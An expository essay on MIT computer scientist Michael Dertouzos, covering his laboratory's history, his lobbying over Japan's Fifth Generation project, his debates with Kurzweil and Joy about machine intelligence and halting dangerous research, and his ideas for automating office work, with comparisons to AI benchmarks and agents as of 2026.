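# Michael Dertouzos on artificial intelligence, automation and human-centered computers

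## Dertouzos, MIT's two computing laboratories and his early hopes for AI

Michael Dertouzos (1936–2001) was a Greek-born computer scientist who ran one of the two main computing laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for twenty-seven years, until his death. He came from Athens to the University of Arkansas on a Fulbright scholarship, took his doctorate at MIT in 1964 and immediately joined its faculty. MIT CSAIL's *Michael Dertouzos*, a memorial by his colleague Victor Zue, describes the rest of his career. In 1968 Dertouzos founded Computek, which made graphical display terminals. In 1974 he became director of Project MAC, MIT's large government-funded computing project, which he renamed the Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) a year later.

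Dertouzos wrote for general readers as well as engineers. With Joel Moses, his associate director, he edited *The Computer Age* (1979), a collection of essays looking twenty years ahead, and contributed a chapter titled "Individualized automation". *What Will Be* (1997) described how networked computers would change daily life. His last book, *The Unfinished Revolution* (2001), criticized how hard computers were to use and set out a plan for fixing them.

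Dertouzos called the plan human-centered computing. He wanted computers designed around what people want to do, so that people would not have to adapt to machines. The plan rested on five technologies. Natural interaction meant mainly speech, with machines that understood enough to talk back and be useful. Automation would give machines the chores that people were doing at the screen with their eyes and fingertips. Individualized information access would let each person find what they wanted with less work, helped by the Semantic Web, a scheme for labelling the Web's contents by meaning. Collaboration covered tools for working with other people across distance and time. Customization would fit each machine to its owner, so software makers would no longer feel the need to supply every conceivable feature. Dertouzos compared the five technologies to a car's gas pedal, steering wheel and brakes,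 and expected human productivity to triple.

Nothing on that list requires a machine as intelligent as a person. Eighteen years earlier, Dertouzos had described much the same goal but thought more intelligent machines were the way to reach it.

### Project MAC and its two successors

MIT launched Project MAC in 1963 with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The project worked mainly on time-sharing, which lets many people at separate terminals use one large computer at once. MIT's artificial intelligence group, which John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had started in 1959, joined the project but never settled into it. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history based on interviews and archived memos, explains why.

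The tension between Project MAC and Minsky's AI group came partly from their different purposes. Patrick Winston, who later directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (AI Lab), said that Project MAC existed "to advance the art of computation", while Minsky's people wanted to understand intelligence itself. The groups also differed in culture. The AI group's young programmers disliked the project's hierarchy and its time-sharing system, so they wrote their own system. The rest was office politics. The AI group received about a third of the ARPA money, but much of the remainder went to Multics, a huge time-sharing system, and in 1970 Minsky complained in a memo that his group faced "self-inundation" for lack of space. That year the group left and became the AI Lab. It already had its own rooms, funds and machines, and Winston, then a graduate researcher, recalled that the students "hardly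 even noticed" the split.

That friction came under an earlier director, J.C.R. Licklider, four years before Dertouzos took over. The evidence from Dertouzos's first years suggests that the two labs cooperated. In a 1975 brochure, the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science said that it shared a building with the AI Lab and that members of both worked together on natural language understanding, common system software and a special machine for LISP, the programming language that AI researchers favoured. The AI Lab also worked on robotics, computer vision and problem solving.

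LCS, like its neighbour, did work that now counts as AI. In the 1970s its automatic-programming group tried to write down what expert consultants know in a form that a program could use. The *Programming Technology* section of the laboratory's 1975 brochure described Albert Vezza's interest in knowledge-based pattern recognition, meaning programs that use facts about a subject to interpret data. According to the same brochure, Carl Hewitt was using a message-passing model of computation to help design systems of cooperating "expert" modules. Later, *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, by Szolovits, Kassirer and colleagues, asked the National Library of Medicine for five years of support for the laboratory's medical work, and Zue's group built systems that understood speech.

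Dertouzos's own research at the time was closer to engineering. He studied what he called control robotics, the control of physical processes by automatically programmed microcomputers. A photograph on the brochure's *Micro-Computer Applications* page showed him and a colleague trying to balance an upside-down pendulum with a microcomputer.

MIT reunited the two laboratories on July 1, 2003, forty years to the day after Project MAC began and nearly two years after Dertouzos died. The combined Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) was the largest laboratory on campus.

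### From agnostic to enthusiast

In 1976, Gail Jennes of *People* magazine asked Dertouzos whether machines would ever be more intelligent than humans. Afflictor's *Will The Computer Eventually Be As Common As The Typewriter?* reprints part of the exchange. Dertouzos answered that some scientists thought it impossible to give machines human intelligence and emotions, while others thought machines could learn much more than they had. "Both sides argue from faith; neither from fact," he said. He guessed that computers would get smarter gradually, and more slowly than people were predicting. He did not know whether they would ever match humans, but thought it would probably take a long time if they did.

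By January 1983, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project had given Dertouzos a greater sense of urgency. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had announced the ten-year programme to build computers that could converse, translate between Japanese, English and German, and give expert advice in law, medicine and finance. Dertouzos told the Christian Science Monitor, in *'Thinking' computers*, that the Japanese were using "our best Western ideas" to leapfrog the West. The newspaper reported that he was stunned to find their research goals almost exactly matched his own laboratory's. He was also sure that they wanted world supremacy in computing, citing the ministry's 1980 report and a lunch at which the project's leader, Tohru Moto-oka, hesitated before admitting it. The newspaper added that other scientists and industrialists were less impressed.

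When asked what advantage the Japanese were after, Dertouzos said that people would extend their mental powers by interacting more easily with computers, and that this meant making the computers more intelligent. Ease of use was therefore already the aim in 1983, and intelligence was the means. He gave the example of asking the Library of Congress to find every prime minister who faced at least one war in his or her lifetime. The library holds all the facts, but answering requires connecting who held office, when they lived and which wars their countries fought. He said this required "progressively more intelligent computer systems", with data "structured in knowledgeable relationships".

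Dertouzos imagined some modest uses, such as an automatic stenographer that turned dictation into print, and some more ambitious ones. A computer might listen to an interview and write the story. A personal "bug" with an ear and an eye might record everything that passed through its owner's hands, and later supply the name of a reporter from three months before. A factory manager might tell a computer to raise production by 10 percent, and the computer would do it.

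In the interview, Dertouzos picked up a glass vase to explain why none of this existed yet. A person recognizes the vase instantly, but a computer has to identify it from camera measurements. Measuring the light coming off the vase and obtaining a million intensity readings was what he called the easy part. The computer would then have to work out from those numbers what the object was. Some of the reflections are deceptive, and a human viewer discounts them without noticing. The computer would have to discount them too, and would also need knowledge of mass and gravity. Giving a machine even a little of that perspective, he said, was "monumentally difficult".

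Asked whether this was within reach, Dertouzos answered, "We feel we're on the verge of it", provided engineers could perfect the multiprocessor, a computer in which many processors work together on one task. Existing machines had a single processor that carried out one instruction at a time. By his figures, a home computer managed at most 100,000 instructions a second and the world's biggest computers 100 million. At one instruction per reading, the home computer would need ten seconds to read every number in the picture of the vase once. The biggest machine could spend only about a hundred instructions on each reading every second, and interpreting a scene takes far more than that. Dertouzos concluded that only thousands of processors, linked as tightly as the eye and brain, could provide the necessary speed.

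This is a good argument that machine vision needed speed, but it gives little reason to think machine vision was close. The harder problem in the vase example was knowledge, and a thousand processors would not supply the knowledge about glass needed to interpret the reflections. Dertouzos might have replied, correctly, that applying knowledge also takes a great many instructions, but he did not explain in the interview where the knowledge would come from.

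Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and shared many of Dertouzos's hopes, had been more careful a few months earlier. In a plan of September 1982, quoted in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he wrote that speed alone "will not produce intelligent machines" and that software would be central. His next draft, in May 1983, noted that AI's symbolic reasoning is also harder to divide among processors than numerical calculation. A programmer can divide a numerical calculation before it starts, but the tasks in symbolic reasoning become clear only as the program runs, so they have to be assigned during the run.

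Gordon Bell, a leading computer designer, doubted the hardware too. He wrote in *Challenges in Generating the Next Computer Generation* that there was no evidence that more than a few processors could work effectively in parallel on a single problem. He wanted someone to build a useful production machine with ten processors before anyone tried a hundred or a thousand.

Dertouzos's view changed less between the 1976 interview and 1983 than it first appears. He still did not predict that machines would equal people, and "progressively more intelligent" is close to his earlier "smarter gradually", but he no longer expected progress to be slow. He also had reason to talk up the multiprocessor, since his own laboratory was working on it. His curriculum vitae, *Michael L. Dertouzos Extended Biography*, includes an October 1983 technical report, written with two colleagues, on a facility for emulating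 such machines. His later writing on machine intelligence was much more doubtful.

### Lobbying industry and the Pentagon

Dertouzos wanted the United States to answer Japan with research that looked ten to fifteen years ahead. Companies would not pay for that without help, so he proposed that the government refund 60 or 80 percent of its cost as a tax credit. The government could replace the lost revenue by selling bonds to the public, who would later share in the profits from the research. He also wanted rival companies to pool their early research and then compete on products. He did not think these measures meant abandoning free enterprise or closing the universities. As a child in Greece he had lived through Nazi bombing and communist repression, and he told the Christian Science Monitor that free enterprise was the only system that gave people full opportunity.

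Bell listed a similar set of Dertouzos's proposals and questioned every one. They included $100–200 million for fast computers with AI functions, looser antitrust rules and more openness to foreign researchers. His best objection was that the country had a limited number of computer researchers, so a sudden increase in funding might simply raise their salaries and move them from one employer to another. He also doubted that tax credits would achieve much without a national plan for them to support, and that many American managers knew how to run long-range research.

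Bell was probably too dismissive of antitrust concerns when he denied that the law had held up research partnerships between companies. Roland and Shiman think fear of antitrust suits may help explain why industry was unenthusiastic about joint projects. They report that more than 173 research consortia registered with the Commerce Department between 1984 and 1991, after Congress had reduced the legal risk.

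Dertouzos helped prompt the creation of the first of the big computing consortia, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). He had written to the presidents of American computer companies about the Japanese plan, and early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of Control Data Corporation, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Orlando, partly in response. Dertouzos presented a paper at the meeting on profitable long-range research. The meeting led to the founding of MCC, whose member companies shared research on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. Dertouzos sat on its steering committee. Nineteen companies had joined when it opened in September 1983, and they and their successors invested $300 million in it over the next eight years.

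His part in Strategic Computing, DARPA's large programme in advanced computing, is harder to judge. Kahn suggested a major new research effort to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the fall of 1981, just as the Japanese were unveiling their project. Cooper came to believe that the Fifth Generation posed no great threat, but he saw that it would help to get money from Congress. The two men toured the country to sound out researchers and executives, and found that Dertouzos needed no persuading. "I got on the horn and started screaming", he later said of learning about the Japanese plan. He lobbied the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and by his own account started working with Cooper and Kahn.

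In 1982 Kahn asked for up to $730 million over six years for microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, and justified the sum by competition with Japan. In the May 1983 version of the plan, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival, and a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle were added because Cooper had demanded military uses. The programme ran for ten years and cost about $1 billion.

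Dertouzos said he was "around the table" when the programme was first conceived. Roland and Shiman report this as a claim, alongside a bigger one from Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, who said that researchers like himself had in effect run Kahn's office. They show that Dertouzos knew DARPA well. After a DARPA meeting in Monterey in 1980, he wrote his colleagues a sixteen-page report on the agency's budgets and procedures and attached a hand-drawn seating chart of the dinner, marking everyone with an MIT connection. Before Cooper visited MIT in October 1982, Dertouzos briefed his staff on which of the director's earlier stops had gone best and worst. From 1984 to 1988 he chaired DARPA's advisory committee on information processing. He was a loud and very well-connected advocate for the programme, and his laboratory stood to gain from it, but Kahn produced the plans that DARPA took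 to Congress.

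## Whether machines would become intelligent, and whether to stop the research

In 1998 Dertouzos began a column in MIT Technology Review, where he was much less enthusiastic about machine intelligence than he had been when lobbying against Japan. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), his exchange of letters with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he defined intelligence as the ability to reason, even imperfectly, using common sense. A machine could reason badly and still meet this definition, so it would not have to match people at everything. But it would have to apply common sense to whatever subject came up, so a program that could only book flights would fail.

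In MIT Technology Review's *Let My Computer Serve Me!* (1998), Dertouzos wrote that general machine intelligence was not possible then and would not be in the near future. He said nobody knew how to produce it even in the laboratory, which he estimated was ten years ahead of practice. He also wrote in the column that designers could make computers more intelligent by specializing them in narrow contexts, and he thought it scandalous that musicians, accountants and engineers were still using the same word processor. On the longer run, he argued in the exchange with Kurzweil that nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive. Anyone who predicted it either way was stating a belief, "which is fine, as long as we say so".

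Both of the 1998 claims were correct if "the near future" means the ten years between laboratory and practice. No machine had common sense in 2008, and specialized systems had become more useful. Dertouzos had been agnostic about the longer run since 1976, but he found this position hard to keep because he also wanted to tell people not to worry.

### Faster chips and smarter machines

The people Dertouzos argued with based their forecasts largely on the growth of computing power. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. But in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he wrote that he now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, and he thought this would make an intelligent robot possible by then.

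Dertouzos replied in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter," he wrote. He added that the computers of the time were not intelligent in the normal sense of the word, and that researchers could not foresee the critical technologies that would make them so.

In 1983 he had told the Christian Science Monitor that machine vision was close if engineers could make computers fast enough. He did not mention in the column that he had changed his mind, but he had a good reason to. An ordinary desktop computer in 2000 still could not reliably recognize a vase, even though it exceeded the speed he had given in 1983 for the biggest machines in the world.

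Kurzweil answered that machines were already getting smarter. He had recently talked with someone who spoke only German, using software that translated his English into spoken German and the replies into English. The translation was imperfect, but nobody could have done this a few years earlier. He also thought most forecasters were wrong to assume that progress would continue at its present pace. He believed the pace was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the current rate.

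The arithmetic is correct if progress runs at twice the current pace in the first decade and the pace doubles again in each later decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460 years. But the sum reduces progress to a single quantity and doesn't show which inventions it will include. Kurzweil reported in the same letter that nanotechnologists, who work on building things molecule by molecule, expected self-replicating machines to be feasible in the 2020s, but nobody has built one yet.

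Dertouzos called exponential growth half the story. He wrote that the number of transistors grows, but the needs of the people who use them have hardly changed in thousands of years. In his view, word processors had not helped anyone write better than Socrates or Lao Tzu. This argument is about how much good computers do and has no bearing on whether they could become intelligent.

Dertouzos answered the point about translation more directly. His own laboratory had systems that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin within a narrow context, and he did not call those intelligent either. He argued that calling every advance that "mimics a tiny corner of human behavior" intelligent would exaggerate what the technology could do. He was right that the translator of 2001 was not intelligent. But Kurzweil had said only that machines were getting smarter, and Dertouzos did not say how much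 of human behavior a machine would have to master before he would agree.

Dertouzos was more hopeful in his last book, in a passage that Kurzweil's website reprinted in *Finishing the Unfinished Revolution* (2001). He thought it would be great progress toward intelligent systems if computers could learn from practice and from observing their surroundings, without people programming them, and that everyone would then have knowledgeable programs as advisers. This would take new discoveries, which he saw no basis for predicting. He guessed, "based on no facts whatsoever", that machine learning had a chance of partial success sometime this century.

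Dertouzos dismissed the further idea that machines would build better machines until people became irrelevant. He wrote that it was fun to think about, but that people should worry about it no more and no less than about a gigantic asteroid hitting the planet. With this comparison he gave up his agnosticism about machine intelligence, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, which is very rarely. If nobody has any basis for predicting machine intelligence, its consequences can't be judged equally unlikely.

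### The forecasts in 2026

By Dertouzos's definition, machine intelligence now exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 AI models and 38 tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The scale's zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Its questions resemble an old puzzle: if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? The formula gives a model at zero a score of 50 percent, which is no better than guessing because each question has two possible answers. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a capability of 2.65. With a = 1 for this test, that implies a score of about 93 percent.

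The same study bears on the "tiny corner" objection. On tests with more than 25 results, a single capability number per model accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores, on average. Models that did well on one test therefore tended to do well on others, which would be unlikely if each model were a bundle of unrelated tricks. However, the companies work on many skills at once, which would make scores rise together even if the skills had little in common. Some models also specialized. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Even so, these models have a much wider range than a system that can talk only about the weather.

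The most dramatic example comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

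Dertouzos allowed for imperfect reasoning, so the foolish mistakes these systems still make don't disqualify them. They learned by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, but that doesn't disqualify them either, because his definition concerned what a machine can do, however it learned to do it.

The argument about arms and chips needs qualifying, because computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated that training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50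 percent to about 69 percent. The best model from the last months of the study period used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as the best from the first year.

This is because these programs learn. A learning program can use a faster chip's extra arithmetic to adjust more internal settings against more examples, and it ends up giving different and better answers, whereas a payroll program just prints the same payslips sooner.

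Even so, Dertouzos was right that speed alone does not produce intelligence. Nearly all of the 809 models shared the same basic design, the transformer, which dates from 2017, so the comparison shows what compute adds once there is a method that can use it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at CSAIL, the successor to Dertouzos's laboratory, measured how much the method matters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older kind of neural network from 1997. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this widening gap from very small models to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to even an early transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

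These results also help explain why Dertouzos saw no critical technology on the horizon. The advantage of the better design grows with compute, so a transformer would have looked much less impressive on the hardware of 2000. Many others shared his doubts. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a panel of experts at an MIT robotics conference in 2000, which collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

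It was still a poor forecast. Neural networks that learned from examples were already in use, LSTMs were three years old, and within months Dertouzos himself had named machine learning as a possible route to intelligent systems. He should have said that researchers had some candidates but could not tell whether any would work. His prediction of "a chance" of "partial" success this century could hardly have been wrong, and it came true within the first twenty-five years.

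### Joy's proposal and Dertouzos's case against it

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb goes off only once, but one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas these technologies might require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction. He proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

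His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons on its own, followed by international treaties against biological and chemical weapons in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for commercial technologies, and that checking it would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists willing to blow the whistle on colleagues. The precedent is also weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on making biological weapons in secret.

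Dertouzos replied in MIT Technology Review, without discussing inspections, that the whole proposal rested on an arrogant belief that people can foresee what their inventions will do. Engineers built time-sharing in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Pentagon built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, to avoid buying more computers for its contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information. Radar began as a military device and became essential to air travel, and nuclear weapons research led to nuclear medicine. He argued that even in hindsight, nobody can say whether cars or nuclear power have been good for society on balance. He concluded that research should continue, with everyone "ready to stop, when danger is imminent".

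The examples are weaker than they look because the early assessments were incomplete rather than wrong. Time-sharing did spread the cost of the processor, radar did find enemy aircraft, and nuclear weapons research did produce weapons. Most of what the assessments left out was beneficial. The physicists who built the bomb knew what it was for, and they assessed at least one possible catastrophe in advance. Joy recounts that before the first test they worried about setting fire to the atmosphere and calculated the danger at three in a million.

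Dertouzos was probably right that nobody can add up all the effects of cars, but people could decide that leaded gasoline was a mistake without doing so. Kurzweil similarly proposed giving up particular dangerous capabilities while keeping the rest of the field, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, thought this could at least reduce the dangers. He dismissed Joy's broader version as a utopian fantasy, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought that enforcing it by coercion would create a dystopia.

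Even if Dertouzos was right that the consequences of research are unpredictable, it doesn't follow that research should go ahead. Unpredictability gives us no more reason to expect a pleasant surprise than a terrible one. The decision should then depend on which mistakes can be undone. If a society pauses a line of research unnecessarily, it can start again later, though some people will have died because cures were delayed. It may get no second attempt if it releases something it cannot stop. This favours caution where a disaster would be irreversible, but it doesn't fully support Joy's proposal, because a permanent system of worldwide inspection might also be hard to undo.

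Brown and Duguid agreed with Dertouzos that forecasters had a poor record, but they explained it differently. In 1974, nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, and the country ended up with about 100. In Brown and Duguid's view, forecasters project a technology's current course and forget the protests, regulations and costs that will change it. Warnings also help change it, so a prediction of disaster can be useful by prompting people to prevent the disaster. Dertouzos counted failed predictions as evidence against acting on predictions, but some of them may have failed because people acted on them.

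Dertouzos's rule of stopping when danger is imminent also works only if people can recognize the danger, agree to stop and enforce the decision before the harm arrives. Joy thought they might not have time, because the last step to a self-replicating machine might be small and sudden, whereas the last step to a nuclear weapon was large and slow. Ten hours before it fills its habitat, something that doubles every hour takes up less than a thousandth of it and still looks like a minor nuisance. Brown and Duguid answered that the first artificial replicators would be fragile and depend on carefully controlled surroundings, which would give people time to contain them. That is reasonable for nanotechnology, but less so for software, which already has a worldwide network of computers to copy itself onto. Recognizing that a danger is imminent also requires the kind of prediction that Dertouzos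 said people were bad at.

### Angels, devils and safeguards

Dertouzos was also calm because he believed the ratio of good to evil uses of technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant through the ages. He compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or cut off an enemy's head, and wrote to Kurzweil that "the angels and the devils are inside us."

Even if the ratio stays constant, the damage can grow as tools become more powerful. Suppose that one person in a million would kill as many strangers as possible, or about 6,000 people worldwide in 2000. If they have axes, the police can deal with them. If one of them can make a contagious pathogen in a college laboratory, which was Kurzweil's example, that person could do far more damage than all the others with axes. Good people also get stronger tools and may use them to build defences, but Joy argued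 that it is much easier to use nanotechnology destructively.

Some of the dangers Joy described could arise without anyone intending harm. One was a laboratory accident. Another came from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes Joy condemned but whose reasoning he thought had some merit. In the passage, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that switching them off would amount to suicide. The axe comparison also assumes that a tool does only what its user wants, and people worried partly because an intelligent machine might not.

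Kurzweil rejected broad relinquishment too, but he took the dangers more seriously than Dertouzos did. In Kurzweil (2000), *Promise + Peril*, he had already argued that these technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In his letter he added that a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He listed four safeguards: professional ethical guidelines, regulators, defences designed for each technology and modelled on an immune system, and computer-assisted police surveillance. Joy had already argued that an immune-system shield against rogue nanomachines might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, and that developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

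Dertouzos accepted all four safeguards, but only as partial remedies, because they were "rooted in reason" and reason had often failed to foresee where technology would go. He wanted people to draw on their feelings and faith as well, but he gave no example of a decision about research that either would have improved. His best-known illustration was a story about telling an airline employee that he had stopped flying with the company because of its poor safety record. The man replied that if he was destined to die by aircraft, a plane would find him in his bed. Dertouzos told the story to praise the employee's wisdom, but his own decision to change airlines was the more sensible response to a risk.

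## Handing routine work to computers

Dertouzos wanted computers to take over routine mental work, and he did not think they needed common sense to do it. His 1997 MIT Technology Review article *Creating The People's Computer* opens with a cashier in a Boston department store who scanned the bar codes on his nine purchases, keyed the same information into a second cash register, and then wrote the part numbers on the receipt by hand. Her manager said the central computer was not working. At Logan Airport, a clerk needed 146 keystrokes and 14 minutes to change his ticket from New York to Washington. Dertouzos thought any computer science undergraduate could design a machine to do it in 14 seconds.

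Dertouzos blamed the store's managers for the first delay and twenty years of accumulated software patches for the second. Scott Rosenberg reviewed *What Will Be*, Dertouzos's book of the same year, in *Future Crock* for Salon. He liked the book's complaints about bad technology but thought most of the problems came from human failings or business pressures, which new technology would not remove. Rosenberg was right about the cashier's delay, because the general manager had ordered the duplicate entries.

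Dertouzos also saw a more general problem that managers could not fix. Computers could send one another messages but could not understand them, so people had to read what one machine sent and decide what to type into the next. He compared this to building steam engines that worked together only if people stood beside them with shovels. He wanted "electronic bulldozers" to do this work, and called the change automatization to distinguish it from the industrial automation that had relieved people of physical work. Office work made up about half of the industrial world's economy, so he expected the gains to be huge.

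### Three seconds to Athens

In his main example, Dertouzos takes three seconds to tell his computer, "Take me to Athens next weekend." The computer turns the sentence into an e-form, an electronic form whose entries have meanings that both sides have agreed on in advance. For a flight, the entries would include the date, fare, class and seat availability. The airline's computer replies with its own e-form, and the two machines exchange e-forms until they find an acceptable date and class. Then his computer books the flight. Booking it himself online would have taken ten minutes, so he counted a gain of 200 to 1.

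By 1998, when MIT Technology Review published *Start the e-Bulldozers*, he was using a version of this in his laboratory. When he said "take us to Athens", the program treated "us" as two people who liked business class, and a weekend as three days. It then typed the same codes into the reservation system as a human travel agent would. This still took the machine ten minutes, but he could do something else while he waited.

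That saves time, but 200 to 1 overstates the gain. Most people would look over two business-class tickets to Greece before paying for them. If that took one minute, the gain would be less than 10 to 1. The figure also leaves out the time somebody spent telling the program about his habits, although he could spread that time over many trips.

Some chores are also too small to be worth automating. *What Will Be* describes a "dress advisor", a program that would search its owner's clean clothes for a shirt and slacks to suit the words "informal no clients". Rosenberg made fun of it. The program relied on the same idea of agreed meanings, but people can already find a shirt quickly.

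Dertouzos thought e-forms were fairly easy to build but hard to agree on. Produce wholesalers would have to settle what to list in a form for buying oranges, and X-ray specialists would need another form for sending images between departments. He gave the difficulty of reaching agreement as the reason hardly any electronic bulldozers existed in 1998.

Some programmers expected shared forms to fail as Esperanto, the invented universal language, had failed. They wanted each system to keep its own language and programs to translate between them. Dertouzos replied that translation also depends on shared concepts, so programs could not translate between two computers that had none in common. "Chair" can be translated into French as "chaise" because English and French speakers both know the thing with four legs that people sit on.

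Dertouzos was right that translation needs shared concepts, but people don't have to agree on them in advance. A language model learns that "chair" and the French "chaise" share a concept from the way people use the two words. It can also read a web page that an airline wrote for human customers, even if the airline has never agreed to a standard. Agreed forms are still better where a misreading would be expensive, because a box marked "departure date" leaves little to interpret.

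### The 17-second request

Dertouzos thought the same lack of shared concepts explained why programming took so long. He needed 17 seconds to ask for a program that would record his checks and list them by date or by category, such as food or recreation. He made the request to several people. Master programmers told him to buy one. Good programmers promised it in a couple of hours, then took a day or two to produce a shaky prototype. Inexperienced ones promised it in minutes and generally delivered nothing. The software company Intuit had spent two years and many millions of dollars on Quicken, which did this job and more.

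Dertouzos wrote that a computer took a few thousand to a few million times longer than a person to understand the request, since a day is about 5,000 times as long as 17 seconds and two years is about 3.7 million times as long. He argued that a programmer already knows what a check, a category and a report are, and spends nearly all of the programming time teaching these concepts to the machine.

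The comparison is a little unfair, because the good programmers understood Dertouzos in 17 seconds but still needed a day to do the work. Intuit also used some of its two years for testing, documentation and features he had not asked for. But the diagnosis was good, and AI models that have learned such concepts from human writing can now produce a simple check-recording program from a request as short as his.

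His remedy was less good. In 1998 he called again for specialized software, such as a spreadsheet for accountants with cash reconciliation built in. Professionals would still write most of the code, but ordinary people would add perhaps 1 percent of it to fit the software to their own needs, without thinking of themselves as programmers. People do now program by describing what they want, as he hoped. But the programs that made this possible are far more general than an accountant's spreadsheet, and cash reconciliation is only one of the many subjects covered in their training.

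### The phone that muted the radio

Dertouzos was wary of software that acted on an understanding it didn't have. The maker of his car phone advertised it as intelligent because it muted the radio whenever it made a call. He once heard a friend being interviewed on the radio and called a mutual friend so that she could listen too. The phone muted the radio, and he could not override it.

Dertouzos used the term "fake-intelligence fault" for cases where a programmer builds in a guess about what the user wants, the guess turns out to be wrong, and the user is stuck with it. He wrote that such features never had enough intelligence for the task. He preferred a machine with "massive but unpretentious stupidity", because at least he could control it, and he wanted suppliers to include a Go Stupid command that would turn the intelligent features off. When he imagined the world of 2020 in *Finishing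 the Unfinished Revolution*, this was one of the few faults that computers still had.

He was just as skeptical about software agents, programs that were supposed to roam the Web and do useful work for their owners. In 1998 he called talk of agents "the restatement of a wish", because nobody knew how to make a program understand what it found.

That was fair in 1998, but "always" was too strong. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, so Dertouzos would still have been nearly right about this kind of work. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached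 41.3 percent. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

Dertouzos advised users to ask whether a program's intelligence was worth the trouble it would cause. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, briefing an agent and checking its work takes one, and the person has to do the whole project if the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average project takes 10.75 hours. At 41.3 percent, it takes about 6.9 hours. On these assumptions, the best agent at first added 45 minutes to the average project, and about a year later it saved about three hours, even though it still failed on most of the projects.

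More intelligence might not have fixed the car phone, though. The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can do what a client asked for, whereas the phone correctly did something Dertouzos had not asked for. A human chauffeur might also have turned down the radio when Dertouzos made a call, but Dertouzos could have told him to turn it up again. An override is therefore useful however capable the software is, and more so when the software can spend its owner's money. His own Athens program needed one because it would have tried to book two seats even if he said "us" and meant three people.

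### A threefold rise in productivity

According to figures Dertouzos cited in the 1998 column, manufacturing productivity rose by 17 percent in the 1980s while office productivity fell by nearly 7 percent. Economists argued about whether anyone could measure office productivity properly. He thought the argument hardly mattered, since people with computers everywhere were plainly not working fewer hours or achieving much more. Others believed the boom of the late 1990s showed that computers had begun to raise productivity. *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, was skeptical, pointing out that no recession had yet tested corporate America's enormous investment in information technology.

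In the 1998 column, Dertouzos forecast that electronic bulldozers would raise office productivity 200 to 300 percent by some time "well into the 21st century". He had written 200 to 1 as 20,000 percent, so by 300 percent he presumably meant a tripling. In the 2001 book, he expected human productivity in general to triple, which he said could free two-thirds of the time people spent working.

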